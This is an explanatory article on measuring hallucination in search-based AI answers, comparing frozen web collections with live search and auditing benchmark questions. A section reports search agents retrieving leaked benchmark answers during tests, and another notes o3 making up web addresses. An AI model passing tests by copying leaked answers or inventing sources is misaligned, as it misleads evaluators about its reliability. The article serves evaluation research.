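# Testing hallucination in search-based AI answers with mock search APIs and frozen web collections

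## What is being tested: answers written from search results

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives documents from a search and is supposed to write its answer from them. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the method in 2020, and chat assistants that search the web before replying now work this way. Without search, a model has only what it learned in training, which goes out of date and includes little about obscure subjects. Search supplies newer and more specific text, but the answers still contain false statements. Researchers count these with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. Because the live web changes daily, some benchmarks give every system the same stored pages, called a frozen collection.

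### One question from query to answer

*CRAG*, the Comprehensive RAG Benchmark (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), gives "who acted in Ang Lee's latest movie?" as an example of a multi-hop question, one that requires chaining several facts. A system has to identify Lee's latest film and then find its cast. When CRAG appeared, that film was *Gemini Man*, released in October 2019, with Will Smith, Mary Elizabeth Winstead, Clive Owen and Benedict Wong. Lee has since finished filming *Gold Mountain*, according to a September report by the Chinese outlet 紫牛新闻 (2026), *李安新片低调杀青，原著《金山的成色》讲述华人劳工版的何以为家*, which listed it among the films to look forward to in 2027. Whether an unreleased film counts as the "latest movie" is debatable, and the answer will change anyway once it opens. CRAG therefore records a query time for each question, which determines the correct answer.

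The simplest system uses the question itself as the search query. A component called the retriever then ranks the stored documents by how well they match the query. Older retrievers such as BM25 look for shared words. Newer ones turn the query and each document into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and rank documents by how close their vectors are to the query's. For the Lee question, the top results would probably include a filmography, reviews of *Gemini Man* and news about *Gold Mountain*.

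Whole pages are long, so most systems pass only parts of them to the language model. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline of the kind common in industry for *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. A program cuts the documents into chunks and an embedding model indexes them. The retriever fetches candidate chunks, another model reranks them against the question, and the best ones go to the language model that writes the answer. Its prompt contains the question and the chosen passages. In CRAG's baseline systems, the prompt also includes the query time and instructions to use as few words as possible and to reply "I don't know" when uncertain, which is called an abstention.

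CRAG also lets systems get facts without reading prose, by querying a knowledge graph. This is a database that stores facts as links between named things, such as a link from Ang Lee to each film he directed. Systems query the graph through mock search APIs, programming interfaces that behave like a search service but return results from stored data. For the Lee question, a system could call `movie_get_person_info` with the director's name, pick the most recent film from the reply, and pass its title to `movie_get_movie_info` to get the cast. A search agent, which is a language model that writes its own queries, reads the results and searches again, can do much the same with web pages. It can look up the film first and then the actors.

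### Four ways to a wrong answer

The page with the answer may never reach the model. Researchers measure this with recall, which they define in two ways. Yang and colleagues report the share of questions whose answer is somewhere in the stored results, which they estimate at about 69% for the top five pages and 85% for all 50. *BrowseComp-Plus*, a benchmark of much harder questions for search agents by Chen, Ma and colleagues, reports the share of needed documents that a search returns. Each question has about six evidence documents, which people have verified as supporting part of the answer. A search that finds three of the six has a recall of 50%, even if one of the three contains the answer. When Chen and colleagues replaced the BM25 retriever with an embedding retriever, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rose from 14.58% to 35.42% on the same questions and documents.

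A system can lose the page that holds the answer at several points. *Doctor-RAG* (2026), a method for repairing failed searches, distinguishes a sensible query that fails to retrieve the evidence from a misdirected query. An agent that wrongly assumes Ang Lee's latest film is *Life of Pi*, for example, will search for the wrong cast. Splitting pages into chunks can also hide the answer. When Leung and colleagues asked their system why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the retriever missed the right chunk because the chunk said "the country" instead of "Philippines". Even if the retriever finds the page, a later step can drop it. In CRAG's baseline runs, the answers to over 30% of questions were in the search results but did not fit into the prompt.

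A misleading page can reach the model instead. Usually it is a hard negative, a document or entity that closely resembles the right one but does not answer the question. For example, a page about the 1976 television series *Gemini Man*, starring Ben Murphy, exactly matches the title of Lee's film. Yang and colleagues deliberately put such near-matches into their knowledge graph, such as an entity called "phantom" beside "phantom of the opera". Loosely related text can also mislead the model. Leung and colleagues asked on which stock exchange a company called Retail Emporium trades, a question their documents did not answer. Some highly ranked passages mentioned New York, and the model replied "The New York Stock Exchange."

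In CRAG's baseline tests, giving GPT-4 Turbo search results increased its wrong answers much more than its correct ones. Without search, it answered 33.5% of the questions correctly and 13.5% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. With text from five web pages per question, it answered 35.9% correctly and 28.2% wrongly, and its abstentions fell by 17.1 percentage points. Yang and colleagues attribute the increase in wrong answers to irrelevant search results. The increase was smaller for Llama 3 70B, which guessed more often without search, and whose wrong answers rose from 28.9% to 31.1%. Both models date from 2024, so the figures are better evidence that search can make answers worse than of how often it does so today.

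The model can also misread a good page. It might list Jerry Bruckheimer as an actor in *Gemini Man* when the credits name him as a producer. In a real example from Leung and colleagues, a model was asked for the sentences of two defendants in separate court judgments. It gave one correctly, but then confused the two cases and said that the other defendant had a right to appeal. To see how often misreading happens when nothing else is wrong, Chen and colleagues skipped the search and gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents for each question. It answered 93.49% correctly. Human annotators checked the remaining 6.51% and confirmed that the documents contained the necessary information.

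Finally, the model may ignore the pages and answer from memory. A model whose training text ended before October 2019 would remember an earlier film as Lee's latest, and might name that film's cast whatever the search returned. *FaithfulRAG* (2025), a paper on conflicts between a model's memory and the text supplied to it, estimated how common this is by asking each question twice, once without the text and once with it. It counted the model as having ignored the text if it gave the same wrong answer both times, and as misled if its answer changed to a wrong one that appeared in the text. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the baseline's error rates were 16.4% for ignoring the text and 7.1% for being misled. An unchanged answer is only indirect evidence that the model ignored the text, since it may have read the text but misread it to fit what it remembered.

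Forbidding a model to use its memory can also stop it from answering questions it would otherwise get right. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model under an instruction to answer only from the supplied context. Given three true but off-topic passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs, although it got 83.7% of the answers right without any context. It scored about six points higher with no context than with ordinary search results. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers from memory but replied "Not enough information" when given the retrieved passages. The no-context runs necessarily used a different instruction. The questions were also about well-known people and things, and the model's memory would presumably be much less accurate on obscure subjects.

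The four failures often occur together. When a needed page is missing, the model can rely on a misleading page or its memory instead. Leung and colleagues, who divide RAG errors into 16 types, warn that early errors in a pipeline tend to cause later ones.

### False and unsupported

People call the result of any of these failures a hallucination, but the word has two meanings. The older meaning is text with no basis in the input, such as a detail in a summary that is not in the article. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) recounts that the word spread as models improved, and that many papers now use it for any fluent statement that is factually wrong. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, argues against combining the two meanings. It reserves "hallucination" for text that is inconsistent with the user's input or the training data, and treats factual errors as a separate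 problem because either can occur without the other. Benchmarks built around search mostly follow the newer usage. They call a false statement presented as fact a hallucination, and a statement that the retrieved documents do not support, whether true or false, an unsupported claim.

An answer can be true but unsupported by the retrieved pages. Suppose the only retrieved page is a review that mentions nobody but Will Smith, and the model answers that *Gemini Man* stars Will Smith and Benedict Wong. Wong is in the film, but the model must have taken his name from memory, and a reader who checked the page would not find it.

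The opposite case, a claim that was supported but false, occurred with *Gold Mountain*. On 26 March 2026, Ruimy (2026) wrote in *Ang Lee’s ‘Gold Mountain’ to Shoot Next Month*, on the film site World of Reel, that he could "now confirm" Zhang Ziyi and Fala Chen in the lead roles. Another film site, IONCINEMA, listed the same two actors in *Tracking Shot*. In May, after filming began, Ruimy (2026) retracted this in *Ang Lee’s ‘Gold Mountain’ Begins Filming*, writing that Chen seemed to have dropped out and that Zhang had been "just a rumor". The actual cast was Chedi Chang, Sophia Xu, Yao, Zine Tseng and Owen Teague, and 新浪娱乐 (2026) listed the same five in July in *李安导演新片《金山》开拍 聚焦华人移民美漂*. If a system asked about the cast found only the two earlier pages, it would answer "Zhang Ziyi and Fala Chen" and be wrong, even though both sources agreed. None of the four failures above quite covers this,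 because the search would have found pages on the right subject and the model would have read them correctly.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction into two tests. Both break an answer into separate claims and compare them with a reference text. Under the faithfulness test, the answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under the factual-correctness test, it is a hallucination only if it contains a claim that the reference contradicts, or an untrue specific claim, such as a wrong name or date. Only the faithfulness test penalises the claim about Benedict Wong. If the mistaken *Gold Mountain* pages were the reference, only the factual-correctness test would penalise an answer that repeated their mistake. But it would also penalise an answer that gave the real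 cast, because that contradicts the reference, so this test needs a reference that somebody has checked.

Whether a test measures faithfulness or factual correctness affects the results. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers from three small models for factual correctness, then compared those labels with automatic ones. Some of the automatic labels came from LLM judges, which are language models that grade another system's answers. For most combinations of judge and answering model, instructing the judge to assess factual correctness instead of faithfulness brought its labels closer to the human ones. These answers came from ordinary question answering without search, and Valjakka and colleagues point out that for RAG, faithfulness is often what one wants to measure.

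CRAG nevertheless measures correctness. Its judge compares an answer with a list of reference answers and is not given the retrieved pages. The true but unsupported answer about Wong would pass, and the answer about Zhang and Chen would count as a hallucination even though the model followed its instructions. A low hallucination rate on such a benchmark therefore doesn't prove that the pages support the answers.

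### From Cranfield to CRAG

The idea of a fixed collection is much older than language models. In the 1960s Cyril Cleverdon, at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, compared methods of indexing research papers. What is now called the Cranfield method uses a fixed set of documents, a fixed set of queries, and relevance labels recording which documents answer which query. Researchers can then run any search system on the same material and score it against the same labels. Cleverdon's experiments used index cards, not computers. In the first series, one method went from worst to best after minor changes to how the cards recorded the data, which showed early on that small details of a set-up can affect results more than the method under test.

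Chen and colleagues apply the Cranfield method to search agents, using 830 questions, 100,195 documents and labels from human annotators. Their test also has the method's main weakness, which is that nobody can read every document for every question. Some useful documents therefore have no label, and a retriever gets no credit for finding them.

Question-answering benchmarks shifted evaluation from lists of documents to the answers themselves. TriviaQA (2017), HotpotQA (2018) and Natural Questions (2019) supplied questions with short reference answers, and researchers commonly ran them over a fixed copy of Wikipedia, which made experiments easy to repeat. But most of the questions needed only one fact, and HotpotQA's required linking at most two. Wikipedia is also far tidier than the web, where a rumour about a film's cast can appear alongside the correction.

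CRAG (2024) combined features that earlier benchmarks had offered separately and added mock APIs, which no other benchmark in its comparison had. Its 4,409 questions cover finance, sports, music, film and general subjects. Some concern obscure entities, some have answers that change within seconds, and some rest on a false premise. For each question, Yang and colleagues stored up to 50 full web pages from a commercial search engine, about 220,000 pages in all. The benchmark also includes a knowledge graph of 2.6 million entities. CRAG scores a wrong answer lower than an abstention, whereas older benchmarks mostly measured how closely an answer matched the reference.

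CRAG has three versions: one provides five web pages per question, another adds a knowledge graph, and the third provides 50 pages and the graph. None tests web search, because Yang and colleagues ran the search once, using the question as the query, and every system works from those results. A system that learns the film's title cannot then search the web for "Gemini Man cast", though two of the versions let it query the knowledge graph. BrowseComp-Plus lets an agent send any number of queries to a fixed collection, and GPT-5 sent more than 20 per question.

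## Deciding between live search and a frozen copy of the web

Instead of using a frozen collection, testers can let every system search the live web, as its users do. The score then depends on the day of the test as well as on the system. In April 2026, a search for the cast of *Gold Mountain* would have found the mistaken reports, and by June it could also have found the retraction. Two teams testing identical systems, one in April and one in June, could have recorded different numbers of wrong answers.

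### What changes between two live tests

Search companies don't disclose how they rank pages, and they can change the method at any time. On Chen and colleagues' frozen collection, changing only the retriever raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1%. On the live web, such a change in the retriever would look to testers like a change in the model.

*Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) compared three search providers, Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl, using the same agent, prompt and page-fetching tool on the SealQA-Hard question set. Accuracy was similar across the providers, but the evidence was not. An accuracy score would not show that difference, but a test for unsupported claims might. The experimenters did not interleave the 300 runs, so some of the difference may come from the dates of the searches.

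*Bathys* (2026), a paper on search agents, lists country restrictions on pages and search tool failures among the reasons scores on a fixed set of questions can vary over time. It adds that the software around the model, including its rules for retrying a failed search and for when to stop, can make a large difference to the score. Freezing the pages doesn't remove that variation, so teams also have to keep the software fixed or report it.

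Price is a fairly small obstacle to using live search. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-5 sent more than 20 queries per question, or at least 16,600 for all 830 questions. Brave charges $5 per 1,000 queries, according to its *Alternatives to the Google Search API* (2026), so one run would cost about $83, and three runs each of ten models would cost about $2,500. According to the same page, which is a competitor's sales pitch, Google charges $14 per 1,000 for the searches its Gemini 3 models make while answering. A local copy has no fee per query, so a team can repeat a run as often as its language model budget allows.

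Limits on use can be harder to work around. Brave did not let customers on its earlier standard plans keep any part of the results, and only a separate plan included storage rights. A team without those rights could not save what its systems had read, which it would need to find out why an answer was wrong.

### Search services that closed or changed

Several services that researchers could have used for live tests closed or changed in 2025 and 2026. Microsoft announced on 12 May 2025 that it would close its Bing Search APIs on 11 August, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft ends Bing Search APIs on August 11* (2025). Existing customers lost access too, so nobody can now rerun an experiment that used the APIs. Microsoft's *Bing Search API retirement* recommended a replacement that supplies web data to a language model while it writes. Neowin's *Microsoft pulls plug on Bing Search APIs* (2025)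 relayed a complaint that developers using the replacement could not see the raw data. Without that data, testers can't tell whether the search missed the right page or the model misread it.

In September 2025, Google stopped supporting a URL parameter that put 100 results on one page. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Tests Dropping 100 Search Results Parameter* first reported that it failed about half the time, then that it had stopped working and had broken most tools that track Google rankings. In a webmasters' forum post, Whitey (2025) quoted a Google spokesperson as saying that the company did not "formally support" the parameter. Chen and colleagues had requested up to 100 Google results per query when they collected hard negatives, and repeating that step would probably now take several requests per query.

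Google is also closing its own search API. In *Evolving Programmable Search Engine*, published on 20 January 2026, it gave users of its Custom Search JSON API until 1 January 2027 to move elsewhere. The suggested replacement covers up to 50 websites, and customers who need the whole web have to register their interest through a form. Existing customers get 100 free queries a day and can buy more, up to 10,000 a day, according to *Google's Custom Search API Has an Expiration Date* (Schmalbach, 2026). At that limit, the run of 16,600 queries would take two days.

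Brave introduced a $5 monthly credit in February 2026, which AlternativeTo described in *Brave updates its Search API with a new LLM context endpoint*. The credit pays for 1,000 searches a month at $5 per 1,000 queries. Brave's earlier free plan allowed 2,000 a month.

Some teams buy Google results from companies that scrape them, but two American lawsuits have made these companies' legal position uncertain. Google sued one of them, SerpApi, and a judge dismissed every claim on 20 July 2026 but gave Google 21 days to revive some of them, as PPC Land reported in *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026). The judge held that Google's anti-bot system did not protect copyrighted work in the way the Digital Millennium Copyright Act requires. In the other case, the court let most of Reddit's claims against SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity go ahead. It accepted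 CAPTCHAs and bot detection as access controls under the same law, according to a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). Chen and colleagues used SerpApi to build part of their frozen collection, so making a frozen copy can depend on the same suppliers as live search. Once the copy exists, however, tests on it can continue even if the supplier closes.

### Answers that leak into live search

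Researchers usually publish their benchmarks, which puts the questions and answers on the web. Other people then repost the data and quote examples in papers and blogs. An agent that searches the live web during a test can find one of these pages and copy the answer. If it would otherwise have answered wrongly, the copied answer hides a hallucination and makes the system look more reliable than it is.

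In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured how often three of Perplexity's search agents retrieved copies of the tests they were taking in May and June 2025. The main test was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. The researchers logged every web address the agents retrieved and looked for copies of the exam on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. Each agent retrieved a copy on about 3.4% of the questions. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and between 1.9% and 4.15% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These rates don't measure how much of each benchmark was on Hugging Face.

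The agents were more accurate on the affected exam questions than on the rest, but those questions might have been easier. To check, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the same questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Because few questions were affected, this lowers accuracy on the whole exam by at most half a percentage point. Small differences can still change a ranking, and Han and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were only 2.2 points apart.

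Their method could miss leaks because it checked only for certain names in Hugging Face addresses. When they limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search, which suggests that newer pages on other sites were also helping. Some of those pages may have been legitimate sources, and Perplexity's date filter was incomplete. Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews. The 3% figure therefore applies to Perplexity's agents in 2025 and is not a general leak rate.

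Older benchmarks can leak much more. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check whether the retrieved text revealed the answer, so they could detect leaks on any site. They tested Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research agent on six sets of mostly medical questions. For MedMCQA, which draws on medical exams, the agent retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Exam-preparation sites and forums have copied such questions for years. In a smaller check, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical set.

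Wang and colleagues also estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, but the evidence for that figure is weak. It appears to come from 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.83% on all of them and 20.78% on those where its searches returned no benchmark-related addresses. But it retrieved an explicit answer to only three of the 149, which could add at most about two percentage points. On MedQA and MedMCQA, accuracy was instead higher on the questions without such addresses. The groups probably differed in difficulty, a problem Han and colleagues avoided by asking the same questions twice.

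BrowseComp, the source of Chen and colleagues' questions, normally uses the live web, and some of Claude Opus 4.6's answers came from leaked benchmark material. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the model's published scores in its *System Card* (2026), from 83.97% to 83.73% with one agent and from 86.81% to 86.57% with several agents. For the single agent, Anthropic marked three more answers wrong without rerunning the questions. For the group of agents, it flagged eleven answers, blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and eight of the answers were still correct. Marking every exposed answer wrong can therefore overstate how much a leak helped.

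Both corrections to the total score were small, at about a quarter of a percentage point. Anthropic made somewhat larger corrections for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 74.72% to 74.01% with one agent and from 82.62% to 82.07% with several. All four corrections cover only leaks that an earlier check had missed, so they don't show how high the scores would have been without any checking. A frozen collection can leave out copies of the benchmark, but it can't remove answers that a model learned in training.

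### One live search tool for every model

A compromise is to give every model the same live search service. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) does this in FACTS Search, a test of 1,884 questions in which every model gets the Brave Search API and the same description of how to use it. The data-science site Kaggle runs the evaluations and 994 of the questions are private, which makes it harder for their answers to leak. Three people checked each question, and Cheng and colleagues kept it only if all three judged the answer correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years. This rule makes the date of the test matter less, but it excludes questions such as the one about Ang Lee's latest film.

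Differences between models are easier to interpret when the models use the same search service. OpenAI's o3 answered 74.8% of the questions correctly and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 73.2%. But o3 abstained on 7.3% and Claude on 16.9%, so o3 answered about 18% of the questions wrong and Claude about 10%. If each model had used its own company's search, that gap might have come from the search results.

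The shared tool doesn't make the test repeatable, however, because Brave's index and ranking can change between the day one model is tested and the day a newer model is added to the leaderboard. The test is also weak evidence about a product that uses a different search engine. Brave tells customers that its results and ranking will differ from Google's.

### Which question each design can answer

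To compare finished products, researchers have to use them as the public does. For most of the systems in *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for search agents, people entered each task three times on the product's own website and copied the answers. This tests everything the user gets, including the company's search engine and hidden instructions. But it can't easily show which part caused a false answer, and the company can change any part before the next test.

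Frozen copies of the web differ mainly in how much they keep. CRAG keeps a separate set of web pages for each question, whereas Chen and colleagues pool the pages for all their questions in one searchable collection. Pooling lets researchers change the agent while keeping the retriever fixed, or the reverse. The same agent can still score differently on the live web. GPT-5, for example, scored 59.9% with Google's search, between its two scores on the frozen pages.

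*DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) offers free search over two much larger copies of the web, one with about 87 million English pages collected in 2022 and one with more than 180 million documents from a crawl in late 2024. Nobody chose these pages to fit particular questions, so they suit agents that write long reports on broad subjects. A second function returns the stored text of any page a report cites, so a checker can compare a claim with what the system read, even if the live page has since changed. But both crawls are older than the filming of *Gold Mountain*, so a system could not learn the film's final cast from either.

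A language model can also imitate a search engine by writing the results. Researchers can then choose how many results are misleading, without building an index or paying for searches. Because the pages are invented, this design can test how an agent reacts to bad results but not whether it can find the truth. The results can also vary between runs unless the researchers store them.

| Design | Question it can answer | What it cannot show |
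|---|---|---|
| Finished products on the live web | Which product gives its users the fewest false answers now? | Whether the model or the search caused an error |
| One live search tool for all | Which model makes the best use of this search service now? | Whether a later run would give the same result |
| Fixed pages per question | Which model answers most accurately from the same pages? | How well a system searches the web |
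| Pooled searchable collection | Which agent is better with the same retriever, or which retriever with the same agent? | How either copes with the whole web |
| Web-scale crawl | Which system researches broad subjects best on the same large copy? | How it handles events after the crawl |
| Search engine imitated by a language model | How does an agent react to a chosen mix of results? | Whether it finds true answers on real pages |

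A frozen collection is usually the better place to start for a team trying to reduce hallucination in its own system. A new prompt might lower the rate of wrong answers by only two or three percentage points, and on the live web a change in search rankings could hide that improvement or create a false one. A company that wants to tell the public how often its product is wrong has to test the product itself on the live web, and should give the date of the test.

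## Writing the questions and fixing their answers in time

Questions for a frozen collection need reference answers that were correct when the pages were saved. If an answer is wrong, or was right only at another time, the test counts correct replies as hallucinations.

### Templates and annotators

Yang and colleagues produced CRAG's 4,409 questions in two ways. For 1,984 of them, they started from a knowledge graph. They chose a type of entity and one of its relations, such as a music artist and the artist's first album, and wrote a template beginning "what is the first album of". They then took both the artists' names and the answers from the graph. Multi-hop templates follow two links. For example, a question about who runs a subsidiary's parent company follows one link from the subsidiary to the parent and another from the parent to its chief executive. They wrote more than 600 templates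 and filled them with almost equal numbers of popular, moderately known and obscure entities, so a system can't do well by knowing only the famous ones.

Annotators wrote the other 2,425 questions. They listed things people might ask, such as "what is the most popular action movie in 2023?", then searched the web for each answer and recorded it with the URL of the page that contained it. If the first results didn't have the answer, they searched further.

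Templates make it easy to cover obscure subjects, but they produce some questions nobody would ask. An early version of CRAG included "is the original dialogue of louis, martin & michael different?", with the answer "en", presumably from a template about a film's original language. A competitor reported it in *Data Quality Collection V2, Task-1*, a forum thread from the 2024 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition that used CRAG. Annotators' questions sound more natural, but they are more often about facts that a search can find. The stored pages contain the answer to an estimated 93% of them, compared with 74% of the questions from the graph.

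In *CRAG-MM*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used both methods for questions about photographs, many taken with smart glasses. Someone looking at a car might ask "how much is this vehicle?", which is useless as a web search, so the annotators also wrote a search query that named the car, a 2024 Volkswagen Tiguan. For multi-turn conversations, a language model wrote the first draft, and annotators removed or revised any turn without a single indisputable answer.

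### Eight types and four speeds of change

CRAG's eight question types differ in what a system has to do with the facts it finds.

| Type | What it requires | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | One fact | The authors of a book | 1,205 |
| Simple with condition | One fact that meets a condition | A stock's price on a certain date | 689 |
| Set | A complete list | "what are the continents in the southern hemisphere?" | 403 |
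| Comparison | The same fact about two entities | "who started performing earlier, Adele or Ed Sheeran?" | 536 |
| Aggregation | Counting or combining results | "how many Oscar awards did Meryl Streep win?" | 489 |
| Multi-hop | A chain of facts | "who acted in Ang Lee's latest movie?" | 382 |
| Post-processing-heavy | Calculation or reasoning | "how many days did Thurgood Marshall serve as a Supreme Court justice?" | 180 |
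| False premise | Rejecting the question | "What's the name of Taylor Swift's rap album before she transitioned to pop?" | 525 |

Separate scores for each type can show, for example, that a system finds single facts but leaves items out of lists. Yang and colleagues aimed for a margin of error below five percentage points in most categories. Reaching that margin requires the whole benchmark, and the public test set contains about 30% of it. At that share, the public set would have about 54 post-processing questions, and the margin for a system that gets half of them right would be about 13 points.

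Yang and colleagues also sorted the questions by how fast their answers change. The answers to 437 real-time questions, such as "What's Costco's stock price today?", change within seconds. Another 564 questions are fast-changing, with answers that change at most daily, such as when tonight's Lakers game starts. The answers to 1,007 slow-changing questions, such as who won last year's Grammy, change at most yearly. The remaining 2,401 questions, just over half, have static answers, such as a person's date of birth. All but three of the real-time questions are about finance, so a system that handles stock data badly could score low on them even if it handles other changing facts well.

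### What query time fixes

Suppose that at 11 a.m. Pacific time on 5 March 2024, an annotator asked for Costco's stock price, and the price at that moment became the reference answer. A system tested months later receives the question and the time it was asked. It has to treat 5 March as today, find the price for that date in the stored pages or through the mock API, and ignore any newer price it has.

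The pages have to come from the same moment as the question, so for real-time and fast-changing questions, Yang and colleagues saved the search results and graph data while they were posing the questions. If they had saved the pages a day later, a page headed "today's price" would have shown the price for 6 March, and a system that read it accurately would have been marked wrong against the reference answer. Pages saved a day earlier could not have contained the answer.

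Saving the results at the right moment doesn't guarantee that they are up to date. One question was whether Tesla's stock had done better than Nvidia's "today", with a query time of 23:11 Pacific time on 5 March 2024. A competitor complained in *Data Quality Collection V2, Task-1* that none of the stored pages was from that day. The organisers replied that competitors in two of the three tasks had sources besides web pages, and that "I don't know" is the best answer when the information is missing. The time zone also matters, because it was already 6 March in New York at the query time.

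Systems in the competition did not receive the query time until 24 April 2024, although submissions had opened on 1 April, according to the competition's official page, AIcrowd's *Meta Comprehensive RAG Benchmark* (2024). Before then, a competitor, xiwei_zhou, had complained in *Is there any evaluation on data quality yet?* that answering time-related questions without the query time was "a random guess".

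Outsiders can also find it hard to check an answer that depends on the time. In *Are these evaluation qa values present in qa.json correct?*, saidinesh_pola compared CRAG's share price for the medical company Teleflex, $249.07, with the closing price on 16 February, $251.07. The organisers pointed to the query time. That could explain the difference, since prices move during the day, but they did not confirm in their reply that $249.07 was the price then.

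A query time can't give a unique answer to a question that is ambiguous in itself, although *Revisiting the Solution of Meta KDD Cup 2024* (2024), by one of the competing teams, credits it with making each answer unique. One CRAG question was "which player took home grand slam championship in 2017?", and the answer given was Rafael Nadal's victory at the US Open. The organisers defended this, but a competitor listed the six players who won singles titles at the four tournaments that year. A system that answered "Roger Federer", who won two of the titles, would have been right and could still have been marked as hallucinating.

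### Questions with a false premise

False-premise questions test whether a system notices the mistake or invents an answer to fit it. Yang and colleagues, for example, ask about a Taylor Swift rap album. She had not released one when they wrote the question, so the expected reply is "invalid question". Search gives limited help, because few pages list the albums an artist has not made. Even these questions need a query time, because Swift could later release a rap album and make the premise true.

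Under the grading prompt that Yang and colleagues published, the judge accepts only the exact words "invalid question". A reply explaining that Swift has no rap album would fail, although a user would probably find it more helpful. *Honest AI* (2024), by the team that came first on false-premise questions in one of the competition's three tasks, describes a plan to sort questions by type and handle each type differently. If false premises made from templates follow recognisable patterns, a system might learn to spot those patterns without checking any facts.

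Writers of these questions must also check that the event in question did not happen. CRAG labelled "when did meta hold their earnings call in october 2023?" as a false premise, but Meta had held a call on 25 October. The organisers confirmed the error after a competitor reported it. Until they fixed it, the test rewarded systems for denying a real event and counted the correct date as a hallucination. Another question did have a false premise but was not labelled that way. It asked who Chester A. Arthur's vice president was. Arthur had none, but when xiwei_zhou checked CRAG's second version, the reference answer was blank instead of "invalid question".

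### Checking the answers

Yang and colleagues had two people review each question and its labels, and a more experienced reviewer settled disagreements. The team then audited the answers. Two people checked each web question with further searches and agreed more than 90% of the time. Five engineers checked the knowledge graph questions by querying the mock APIs by hand. The audit led to corrections in 5% of the answers, which would be about 220 if the figure refers to all 4,409.

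A further check focused on questions where the baseline systems disagreed with the reference answer, and it changed another 2%. This is an efficient way to find errors because disagreement often indicates one, but it misses mistakes that the systems and the reference share. The engineers' check had a similar gap. The mock APIs return data from the same graph that supplied the answers, so querying them can expose a badly written template but not an error in the graph.

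Competitors went on to find more errors. According to AIcrowd, the second version of the data, released in April 2024, replaced low-quality questions and fixed some answers. The third, in May, added alternative answers and fixed about 100 questions or answers, a little under 4% of the 2,706 questions the organisers had released to competitors. It isn't clear whether the 5% and 2% include these fixes.

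Not every complaint was justified. One competitor looked at about ten questions and listed eight as possibly wrong. The organisers accepted two as real errors, had already fixed one, and defended three. For the other two, they said only that some answers are missing from the stored sources. One of the defended answers was *King Kong* as the winner of the 2006 Oscar for visual effects. The film came out in 2005, but the ceremony was in 2006. One of the real errors was a question about the date of the band After 7's last release, which CRAG had labelled as static even though the band could release more music.

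Other question sets built from knowledge graphs have similar problems. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) found a question that asked when Michael Jordan returned to the NBA, with 1984, the year of his debut, as the reference answer. The paper proposes 1995 instead, but this is incomplete because Jordan retired again and returned a second time in 2001. Another question asked for a time zone, and its reference answer was a list of forms of government.

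CRAG's *Supplemental Materials* say that minor errors will be fixed in future releases, but also that there is no list of errata and that older versions will not be maintained. Anyone who reports a CRAG score therefore needs to say which version they used.

### Working backwards from known answers

Yang and colleagues collected pages and answers together, whereas Chen and colleagues started with 1,266 questions and answers from BrowseComp and had to find pages to support them. One of these deliberately hard questions asks for a publication from before June 2023 about cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. It must have three authors, including one who was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another who holds a PhD. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread*. Knowing the title makes it much easier to find the paper and its authors'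 web pages.

Chen and colleagues therefore gave each question and its answer to OpenAI's o3 model, which could search the web. They prompted it to split the question into clues and give a web address and supporting text for each one. They dropped 124 questions because o3 either produced output in the wrong format or declined to answer, which left 1,142. They then tried to save every page, but o3 had made up some of the addresses, and other pages could not be scraped. They dropped a question if even one of its pages was missing, since a missing clue can make the question impossible to answer. That removed another 137 and left 1,005.

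Fourteen university students then checked the evidence. They marked the passage that supported each clue and decided whether a person could answer the whole question from the documents. If not, they spent at least 20 minutes searching before giving up. The work took more than 400 hours, or about 24 minutes per question, and 830 questions passed. In a check of ten examples from each student, agreement averaged over 80%. Students who had made a mistake rechecked all their earlier work.

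Most of the 175 questions that failed lacked enough evidence, but some were unsuitable for other reasons. Forty-two needed distances from Google Maps, which a collection of saved documents can't easily supply. Thirteen were ambiguous, including one that asked for the username of a story's author when the story credited three. A few were wrong, including one that asked for a book whose author later returned to acting, when the author and the actor were two people with the same name.

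Chen and colleagues lost 436 questions, or 34%. Removing the ambiguous and mistaken ones improves the test, but the other losses were not random, so they make it less representative of BrowseComp. About 60% of the losses happened before any person looked at the evidence, and depended on what o3 could find and what the scraping software could save. The remaining questions probably rely more on pages that are easy to find and save, and they may also be easier for search agents. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias towards pages that o3 finds easily, and o3 is also one of the agents they tested.

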